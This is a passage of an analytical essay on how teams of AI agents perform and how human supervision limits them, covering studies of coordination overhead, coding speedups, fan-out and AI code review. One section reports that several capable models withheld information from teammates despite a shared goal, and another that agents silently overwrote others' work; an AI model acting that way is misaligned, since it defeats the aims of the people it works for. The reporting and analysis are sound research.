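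Crafting in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The orchestrator split this work among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and the third made the wall. The messages between them used up much of the budget.

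The sequence of steps explains why a team could not gain anything in Minecraft, but not why it lost half of its successes. An orchestrator that gave the whole job to one agent would have lost very little. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the team worked, and better models or instructions could remove it.

Kim and colleagues matched the budgets by giving each member of a team fewer steps than a single agent, so that teams could not win merely by doing more work. It is unclear how well this worked. They report an average of 4,800 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt for every form of organization, but also that teams with an orchestrator had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents. Since the average success rate was almost the same, 46.3 percent for these teams and 46.6 percent for single agents, the teams must have used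 about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favours the teams, and they would probably have done worse on an equal budget.

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, compared with 27.7 for a team with an orchestrator and 44.3 for a hybrid team. From these averages, Kim and colleagues derived a formula for the number of turns with n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. But the averages behind it came from teams of at most four agents, which differed in form as well as size. Independent teams of three took 11.4 turns, while debating teams of three took 26.1. The exponent of 1.724 may therefore reflect the form of the team as much as the number of agents, and it is a weak basis for predictions about larger teams.

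An orchestrator uses the extra turns to check the agents' work. Agents working alone forgot or ignored earlier facts in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3 percent. Members of hybrid teams misread messages, claimed the same work or lost track of what the others had done in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent in teams with only an orchestrator.

In the paper, single agents failed 53.4 percent of the time and independent teams 63 percent, or 1.18 times as often. The paper's error "amplification" figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralized ones, are estimates from the agents' logs of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are easy to misread as increases in the failure rate.

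### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues concluded that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of tasks. A capable agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination overhead stays the same.

The threshold comes from a statistical model of all 260 results. Ignoring some smaller terms, the model makes the effect of additional agents proportional to

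0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. Additional agents help as long as the expression is positive, so up to s = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45 percent.

But the 0.040 is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would allow a threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as their most robust result, but the 0.236 on which it depends did not pass their strictest statistical test. The term that passed was the one for the single agent's success rate on its own, which shows only that teams do well where single agents do well.

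The threshold got better support from a direct check on bug fixing and command-line tasks, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. However, each success rate was measured on only 20 problems, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. A simpler explanation, that teams help most on tasks that divide naturally, also fits the table better than the threshold does. Single agents scored about equally on financial analysis, web research and command-line work, but only financial analysis, which divides most naturally, gained much from teams. Six types of task are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

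The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), fairly describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". A company deciding whether to set up a team of agents could first measure how often one agent succeeds at the task, and should also ask whether the task can be split up.

### Adding agents to a coding project

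Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, increased the total amount of work with team size and measured how long the work took. Each team had one to five identical agents, built on Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026). The three projects were a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and a program that draws a picture. Each project had 20 subtasks, and each subtask had an automatic test.

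The researchers varied how many subtasks depended on others. In the most divisible version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain and 10 were independent, and in the most sequential version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers also gave some teams fixed assignments and let the agents in others choose their own subtasks and discuss the choice.

| | Assigned subtasks | Self-organized team |
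|---|---|---|
| Median speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

At a speedup of 0.88, a job that takes one agent 10 minutes takes the team 11.4 minutes. The medians combine projects of every structure and teams of different sizes, so they do not show how five agents perform on an easily divided project. As Amdahl's law predicts, the speedup was greatest when most subtasks were independent, and the most sequential projects gained almost nothing.

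Self-organized agents interfered with one another's work. Sometimes two agents edited the same file at once, and one silently erased the other's changes. An agent might also replace a file that a teammate had written in an earlier round, or start on a function before anyone had written the one it depended on. These conflicts caused many of the failed tests. The count of failed tests includes failures that occurred while the work was still in progress, so it isn't evidence that the finished programs were worse.

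Agents also spent whole rounds sending messages without completing anything. Some tried to take the same subtask, others were still discussing what to do next, and occasionally they sent each other encouragement. These rounds still used tokens, and larger teams sent more messages.

In self-organized teams, token use rose with the number of agents, but speed did not. Assigned teams typically used tokens about as efficiently as a single agent. On sequential projects, however, they used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

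Self-organization had one advantage. An agent that finished early could take over work that a slow teammate had not started, while teams with fixed assignments had to wait. These waits were short because the subtasks were small. On longer tasks, messages might take up a smaller share of the time, and being able to reassign work might matter more.

Mieczkowski and colleagues treat Amdahl's law as the upper limit on a team's speedup, but that limit can be too low for these projects. The law assumes that everyone else waits while one worker does the sequential part. In the mixed version, one agent could work through the chain of ten subtasks while another did the ten independent ones. If all subtasks took equally long, two agents would be twice as fast as one, while the limit under Amdahl's law is a speedup of only 1.33. Teams that fell short of that limit were therefore even further from what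 a well-organized team could do.

On any project, a team can always avoid a result below 1 by letting one member do everything while the rest stay idle. The 0.88 therefore reflects the agents and their tools rather than the project. Giving each agent its own working copy of the code, as programmers can do with Claude Code, would prevent some of the damage.

### Tokens per agent

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams by having between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop, a library catalogue and a cinema booking system. The agents worked as product managers, architects, engineers or project managers. All of them used a version of Kimi K2, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025.

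Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents for almost all of the applications, so the researchers concluded that teams of about this size are the most efficient. Total token use rose with every increase in team size.

An invented example shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a project needs 64,000 tokens for planning, however many agents take part. Each agent uses another 5,000 tokens, and communication among n agents uses 1,000 × n² tokens.

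| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 21,000 |
| 32 | 1,248,000 | 39,000 |

Tokens per agent are lowest at eight agents, where n = √(64,000/1,000). However, if all three teams build the same application, eight agents use 2.4 times as many tokens as one. The average per agent is lower only because the planning tokens are divided among more agents. Adding agents that contributed nothing would lower the average in the same way, as long as they used few tokens.

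Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not directly capture quality or completion time. A company would want to know how much a working application costs and how soon it will be ready. The experiment does show that total cost keeps rising as agents are added, and that beyond about eight agents, each additional one also raises the average cost.

They also built a software version of Brooks's surgical team, in which a coordinator directs specialists that rarely exchange messages with each other, and tested it on five applications with an older Moonshot model. The team completed 84 percent of the required functions on average, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an earlier system that gives agents the roles of a software company. But the surgical team used four times as many tokens and almost six times as much time, so the comparison is weak evidence of which structure is better.

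The surgical team completed 85.7 percent of the functions and took 214.5 seconds, while Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, completed 82 percent and took 159.7 seconds. Most of the extra time came from one of the five applications. The reported token counts are about equal, but at least one pair cannot be right, because both systems are listed as writing more than 850 lines of code with 1,174 tokens. These results show no clear advantage for the surgical team over one good agent.

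### Agents that each own one part of a solution

Dividing a task works better when every agent learns how its choices affect the others. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, tested this with a puzzle whose parts interact strongly. Nine robots have to cross a small grid containing walls without colliding. Three agents each control three robots and plan their routes. The agents all run on GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

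In each round, every agent gets up to three attempts to improve its own routes while the other routes stay fixed. A program then tests each proposal against the whole plan, accepts the best one, and reports collisions. Once an agent's robot has collided with another agent's robot, the agent can see the other robot's current route.

For comparison, one agent planned all nine routes. In another version, three such agents worked in parallel on the same plan, and the program kept the best proposal from each round. The researchers ran each version 20 times on each of two maps, except the team without information about other agents' robots, which they ran ten times on each. The table shows how many more time steps each version's plans took than the shortest possible plan, with 100 steps added for each collision. The shortest plans take 144 and 147 steps in total for all nine robots.

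| Who plans the routes | Final plans without collisions | Mean excess, maps 1 and 2 | Mean search time in seconds, maps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 39 of 40 | 12.0 and 19.5 | 613 and 538 |
| Three agents, each planning all routes | 37 of 40 | 18.9 and 21.6 | 326 and 326 |
| Team of three, one proposal accepted per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9 and 7.2 | 481 and 482 |
| Team of three, best combination accepted | 40 of 40 | 5.4 and 12.8 | 340 and 310 |
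| Team of three that knows nothing of other agents' robots | 2 of 20 | 313.1 and 181.4 | 326 and 178 |

The teams found better plans than the single agent, though on the second map the difference in means could be due to chance. They also asked the model more often. On the first map, the team that accepted one proposal per round needed 47 answers, compared with 28 for the single agent, and cost 23 cents per run instead of 16.

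The agents in the last row of the table were in a position like that of the battleship's designers working without news from one another. In six of the ten runs on the first map, every agent soon found the shortest routes that kept its own robots from colliding with each other. No agent then had a reason to change its plan, so its robots kept running into other agents' robots. All three agents were copies of one model and could plan well, but they failed because they lacked information. This supports the earlier argument that copying does not remove interdependence.

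The search was about 30 percent shorter when the program tested each combination of proposals and accepted the best one than when it accepted a single proposal per round. When the program merged all proposals without testing them together, the plan got worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map, and the search was not significantly faster than with one proposal per round.

Ilin and Richtárik also proved how quickly such a team approaches the best solution. If agents know exactly how their changes affect the other parts, each round removes on average at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, where

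α = μq / κ

Here each agent finds a share q of the possible improvement in its own part, and μ (mu) describes how much of the gap the agents could close by changing one part at a time. The number κ is how many groups are needed to sort the parts so that no two in the same group can affect each other. It is not Gunther's coefficient. On the first map, μ was 0.43, q was 0.66 and κ was 3, so α is about 0.09, or 9 percent a round.

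If every part can affect every other, κ equals the number of agents. With μ and q unchanged, the guaranteed progress per round for a team of 30 would be a tenth of that for a team of three. The guarantee is pessimistic, because parts that could conflict often don't. In the team that accepted one proposal per round, the measured losses corresponded to a κ of about 1.5, which gives progress of 19 percent a round. Conflicts were common in the first round, when nearly every agent changed its routes, and rare once the plan had no collisions.

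A team working this way can also get stuck when progress requires two agents to change their work together, for instance when two parts of a program need a new interface between them. More rounds or more agents of the same kind do not solve this, because someone has to see both parts at once.

The paper also reports that six agents took about half as long as one on a larger puzzle with 18 robots, with medians of 595 and 1,200 seconds. The puzzle combined the two maps as separate floors of a building, and the researchers assembled the six-agent runs from recordings of the three-agent teams. Robots on different floors never met, so the six agents were in effect two teams of three working in parallel. The single agent needed 1,149 seconds on average for both floors, almost exactly the sum of its times for the two maps. Two single agents with a floor each would probably have gained much of the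 same speedup, so the result is weak evidence of how a closely connected team performs as it grows from three agents to six.

### Mixed teams and shared information

Different models should make less similar mistakes than copies of one model, so correlated errors might limit mixed teams less. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Yingxuan Yang and colleagues, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, as evidence that teams can be more accurate when their agents have different strengths or use different models.

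Kim and colleagues tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on web research. Mixed teams that debated scored 53 percent with OpenAI's models, compared with 50 percent for strong models only. The figures were 47 and 37 percent for Anthropic's models, and 42 and 43 percent for Google's. With about 100 questions per test, differences of one or three points could easily be due to chance.

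The tests also covered 13 mixed teams, some of which combined models from different companies. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 percentage points higher on average than teams of strong models only, and most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger member. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower. Teams with both strong and weak models did better when the strong ones were workers than when they were the orchestrator. These tests change ability and variety at the same time, so they can't show the effect of variety alone. A better test would combine different models that are equally good on their own.

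The need for variety may be greatest in research. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5 percent of 4,000 research ideas from language models, or about 200, were not duplicates. This makes it reasonable to worry that a million copies of a model would keep proposing the same ideas. The figure depends on the model and the prompt, so newer models or more varied instructions could raise it.

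A team also has to make use of what its best member knows. In *Multi-agent teams hold experts back* (2026), Aneesh Pappu and colleagues reported that teams can be worse at solving problems together. Mieczkowski and colleagues connect this with language models' tendency to be agreeable, which may suppress useful disagreement. An agent that gives way too easily is little use as the second reader Deutsch wanted, even if it has spotted a mistake.

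Some models fail to share information at all. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in groups where every agent was told to maximize the group's revenue and could help others at no loss to itself. Groups using OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while groups using the weaker o3-mini (January 2025) reached 50 percent.

To find out why, the researchers replaced one side of the agents' communication with an automatic program. They found that several capable models withheld information, although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit rules about what to send and when roughly doubled the performance of models that were willing to share but less able. These improvements suggest that much of the loss came from the models' behaviour rather than the task. The results also weaken the assumption that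 AI workers will pursue a common aim simply because someone gives them one.

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) similarly reports that models that do well alone often do much worse when they have to collaborate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code performed worse than one alone.

### Whether stronger models change the result

Kim and colleagues tested two of Google's models alone and in teams of three, five, seven and nine agents. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. The stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best with fewer than seven when the agents debated, and gained little beyond five when they had an orchestrator. Both models did better in some teams than alone, but neither kept improving up to nine agents.

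The best team size therefore depends on the model as well as the task. If the 45 percent threshold holds, a better model will need a team for fewer of today's tasks. But its users will probably give it harder tasks, where a single agent again fails more than half the time and a team could help.

Better models could reduce several of the losses in these experiments. An orchestrator can learn to leave a short series of steps to one agent, and agents can learn to claim a file before editing it or to pass on what others need. Kim and colleagues deliberately gave all models the same instructions rather than tailoring them to each one, so part of the loss may have been avoidable even with those models. They also suggest that agents might one day exchange internal representations instead of text, as Patel expected, which could reduce the overhead of communication.

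Other limits would remain even if the agents improved. Ten coding steps that build on one another must still be done in order, and two robots can't occupy the same square. Better agents can find such conflicts earlier, but they still have to tell one another about them and check the result.

The newest model in the experiments with published team sizes is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so the measured losses may not be typical of current systems.

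### Thousands of agents

Companies and research groups already use far larger teams than those in the experiments, but their reports rarely include a fair comparison with a single agent. For example, according to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A system that uses so many more tokens should produce better answers even if the agents gain nothing from working together.

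The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes research that found the apparent advantage of teams comes largely from using more computation, though with important exceptions. The extra computation matters a great deal to a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips, where every agent added to one project takes computing power from another, but it matters less to someone who needs an answer quickly and can afford the extra tokens.

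Asaria and colleagues at Transformer Lab describe a much larger system, Research City, with about ten thousand AI researchers. That number counts every agent that has done research there, so fewer may have worked at the same time. They built it partly because large groups of agents can organize themselves without anyone planning it, as METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026.

A few hundred of the agents are principal investigators, who belong to laboratories and keep a lasting record of their work. A person announces a research topic and a budget, and each investigator decides whether to apply. Three AI judges score every proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. An investigator who wins a grant directs roughly a hundred agents.

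This arrangement avoids most of the roughly 50 million possible links between pairs of ten thousand agents. Agents outside a group see only the proposal it receives and the report it produces. Laboratories learn of one another's results mainly through papers and occasional conferences. The design follows the same principle as Parnas's modules, and it suits research questions that different groups can pursue separately.

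Agents can write proposals with little effort, which also gives judges more to read. One small call for proposals attracted almost a hundred. With three judges reading each one, that means about 300 reviews before any research begins. Asaria and colleagues are considering an application fee, a limit on proposals per laboratory or a quick first selection. All three would protect the judges' attention in the way Simon recommended.

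Its first topic was how to improve the training of language models. The laboratories submitted about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. Without being told to, they converged on "growth", which means building a model from a smaller one that is already trained. One laboratory reported that growth reached the same quality as training from scratch with about 30 percent less computation, even after counting the computation used to train the small model. It repeated each version of the experiment three times, and the gap was far larger than the variation between repetitions.

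Other laboratories in the system tested the claim separately and did not all get the same answer. Their disagreement is a good sign for the checking, since agents built on similar models could easily have repeated one another's mistake. The agents may have converged on one idea because it was the most promising approach, or because they thought too much alike. No outside researchers had reviewed the papers when Asaria and colleagues published their account.

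Nobody yet knows whether ten thousand agents in this arrangement would achieve more than a hundred, or more than the same number working independently. Asaria and colleagues plan to give the same topics and computing budget to an unorganized swarm and to agents under a central planner. They cite one small precedent, in which 16 agents organized with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with an equal budget.

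## Human supervisors as the limit on many AI agents

In most companies and laboratories, a person still writes an agent's assignment, reads the result and decides whether to use it, so the number of agents that can do useful work depends partly on how much human attention each one needs.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers faced this problem before AI agents existed, when one operator had to direct several machines. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term fan-out for the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. It depends on how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress without attention (neglect time) and how much of the person's time it then needs (interaction effort):

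fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction effort

If an AI agent works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's time, the fan-out is 1 + 50/10 = 6. Five agents work while the person deals with the sixth.

Agents that can work alone for longer don't necessarily let one person direct more of them, because longer work usually takes longer to review. Suppose an agent works for t minutes and the person then spends rt minutes reviewing the result, where r is a fixed fraction. The fan-out is 1 + t/(rt) = 1 + 1/r, which doesn't depend on t. At r = 0.2, one person can direct six agents whether each task takes 50 minutes or 50 hours. Halving r to 0.1 raises the number to 11.

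Longer tasks raise the fan-out somewhat if part of the person's time on each task is fixed. If each assignment takes five minutes to write and a tenth of the task's length to review, the fan-out is 6 for 50-minute tasks and about 10 for 500-minute tasks, but it never exceeds 11, however long the tasks are.

Olsen and Goodrich gave two other examples in which longer neglect time doesn't help. An operator can ignore a slow robot for longer, but the robot gets less done. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more time than the operator saved.

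The formula also assumes that agents finish at convenient intervals. If working and review times vary at random, as in the queue at the manager's desk, a person supervising six agents completes about 4.8 reviews an hour instead of 6. The person has nothing to review about a fifth of the time, yet finished agents wait an average of 14 minutes for a review to start.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested a similar formula with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots, more than anyone could use. On average, people kept 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if they bounced off, and 5.1 if they planned a way around. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for robots that planned a way around rose to 9.1.

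Each robot needed more attention, however, when more of them were active. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed, the average number active rose from 1.6 to 4.4, and the estimated effort per robot rose by about 40 percent. They attributed the increase to the work of deciding which robot needed help next and remembering what it had been doing. A person supervising AI agents has the same problem when returning to one agent's code after reading the work of five others.

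People also stepped in before a robot needed help, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) that the two most common formulas overestimate fan-out for this reason. A robot's ability to work alone sets an upper limit on how many robots one person can supervise, but the actual number also depends on how long the person thinks a robot can manage. The estimate of six agents in the example is therefore probably optimistic.

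### Liang's model of human effort

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers an explanation of why the human effort a task needs should grow with its length. The model treats a task as E decisions. A share ν (nu) of them are new to the agent, which means it can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the task into suitable pieces:

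human effort = (ν + v + c + d) × E

Here v, c and d are the effort spent per decision on checking, correcting and dividing, measured in units of the effort of specifying one new decision.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of decisions are new and the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision. A much better agent reduces this to 0.36, so a task of 1,000 decisions takes 360 units instead of 840, and a task of 2,000 takes 720 instead of 1,680. Even with the better agent, doubling the task doubles the human effort. Of the 0.36 units, 0.30 go to specification, which even an agent that made no mistakes would need.

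Liang acknowledges that the proportionality between total effort and task size is "assumed into the model". The model treats each of the four kinds of effort as proportional to task size, so their sum must be too. The simulations can't test this assumption, because they apply the same probabilities to every decision.

Another result, which Liang treats as a real discovery, is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or doesn't grow at all. But this also depends on holding the four amounts per decision fixed. Liang grants that if any of them fell as the task went on, effort could grow more slowly than the task.

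Learning during a task could have this effect. Suppose the first decision is new, the second has a 1/2 chance of being new, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The first 1,000 decisions would then include about 7.5 new ones, and the next 1,000 would add about 0.7. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail, but argues that current agents don't learn this way, because they add to their context during a task without changing their weights. An agent that recorded the person's answers and consulted them might still have part of the effect.

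Automatic tests could remove most of the checking, but a person must still tell the agent what to build. Human effort stops growing only if the person can also state the whole goal in advance, as in some chip-design problems. Liang gives the example of asking an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request takes one sentence, but if the agent proposes an app that is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months, the person may object and have to specify preferences they did not know they had.

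Liang also predicts that better agents will make the best team of people smaller. If n people share a project, the model gives

time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

where c is now the total human effort per decision. Each additional person adds β (beta) for keeping everyone informed and γτ (gamma times tau) for integrating that person's output, where τ is the factor by which AI multiplies it. The project finishes soonest with

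n = √(cE/(β + γτ))

people. The first two rows of the table use Liang's numbers, and the others change one or two of them.

| Case | Best team size |
|---|---|
| No AI, 5,000 decisions | 100 |
| AI multiplies output by 10, same project | 18 |
| The same, but integrating output costs nothing | 32 |
| AI multiplies output by 10, project ten times as large | 58 |
| The same, but integrating output costs nothing | 100 |

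Most of the fall from 100 to 18 happens because AI leaves less human work in a project of fixed size. A company that used its agents to take on larger projects might keep much larger teams. Liang chose all the numbers for illustration and mentions small startups that outperform larger organizations but measures none of them, so the shrinking team is a prediction. In the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood recommends smaller teams as an obvious first step for companies that use AI, but the study the article describes did not compare teams of different sizes.

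### One company's attempt to double its output

Software companies provide the best evidence on how human checking changes when agents write more of the code. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before the changes join the main code.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

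The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it removes changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the exact figure is uncertain. The increase doesn't seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

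| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

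He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that the company merged barely changed, though this means little when reviewers have become more lenient or are themselves AI. None of these measures would detect code that works now but will be hard to change in two years.

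The company gave its developers unlimited AI use and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an average for the industry.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using AI undetected. Across three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180 percent and software releases by 30 percent.

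| Measure | All tools, times the earlier level | Autocomplete only | Model fitted to autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 3.28 | (starting value) |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The last column comes from a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with a fixed amount of human effort. If the earlier stage produces x times as much as before, the next produces

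(0.75 × x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that has to go with it. Even with unlimited code, the next stage could produce at most 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as much. Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to fit the autocomplete figures, so the close match is not an independent test.

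Their explanation, that human work at the later stages limits what AI can add, is plausible, and the company with too few reviewers is an example. But several features of the data exaggerate the contrast between 180 and 30 percent. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues report no effect of these agents on releases. Without the agents, commits rose by about 140 percent. Developers may also put more into each release, or do more work on the same project, and neither would raise the last two measures in the table.

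Customers may be part of the limit. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

More capable agents also help at later stages. The model fitted to autocomplete predicts only about a third of the gains in files, commits and pull requests from interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between written and released software may narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

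Researchers at AI companies use agents even more heavily. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the agents in its research organization ran for about 25 hours for every workday of human labour. Yet people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain cases.

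The 3.1 figure does not measure fan-out, because agents can run overnight or start other agents, and researchers have other work besides supervising them. OpenAI also didn't report how long the interventions took, and a one-line correction takes far less attention than an hour of debugging.

Agents seem to have reduced some demands on people at OpenAI. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. If researchers are getting this help from agents instead, the teams have more time for other work, including checking what agents produce.

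### AI reviewers

One reply is that AI can also do the checking. A company that runs a thousand agents to write code can run another thousand to review it, so review capacity would grow with output. The company that He and colleagues studied did much of this within a year. Its developers undid more changes than before, but the share of changes they undid did not rise.

People still spend time checking what AI reviewers produce. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The results didn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code, although interviews suggested that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review.

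AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging.

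In open-source projects, much of this code gets no visible human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30 percent of those from contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". The rate for these contributors was only about 50 percent before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

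Counts of reviews and comments don't measure what share of real errors an AI reviewer catches, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate these tools. That share matters if people rely on the AI to choose which changes they read. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 150, including 80 of the faulty ones. People who read only the flagged changes check 15 percent of the total, but 20 faulty changes remain among the 850 that nobody reads.

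An equally good second reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would catch 16 of those 20. A copy of the first reviewer might miss almost all of them, because copies tend to make the same errors.

People can estimate how many errors get through by reading a random sample of the unflagged changes. In this example, a sample of 400 would usually give the faulty share to within about 1.5 percentage points, even with ten million unflagged changes instead of 850. This counts against Liang's claim that learning how far to trust an agent takes effort in proportion to the task. For errors that are common and easy to repair, a fixed amount of human checking can be enough for any number of agents.

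Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one change in 10,000 would delete customers' records, people would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen changes without finding one that did. They would have to start again if the company switched to a new model, because its mistakes might be different.
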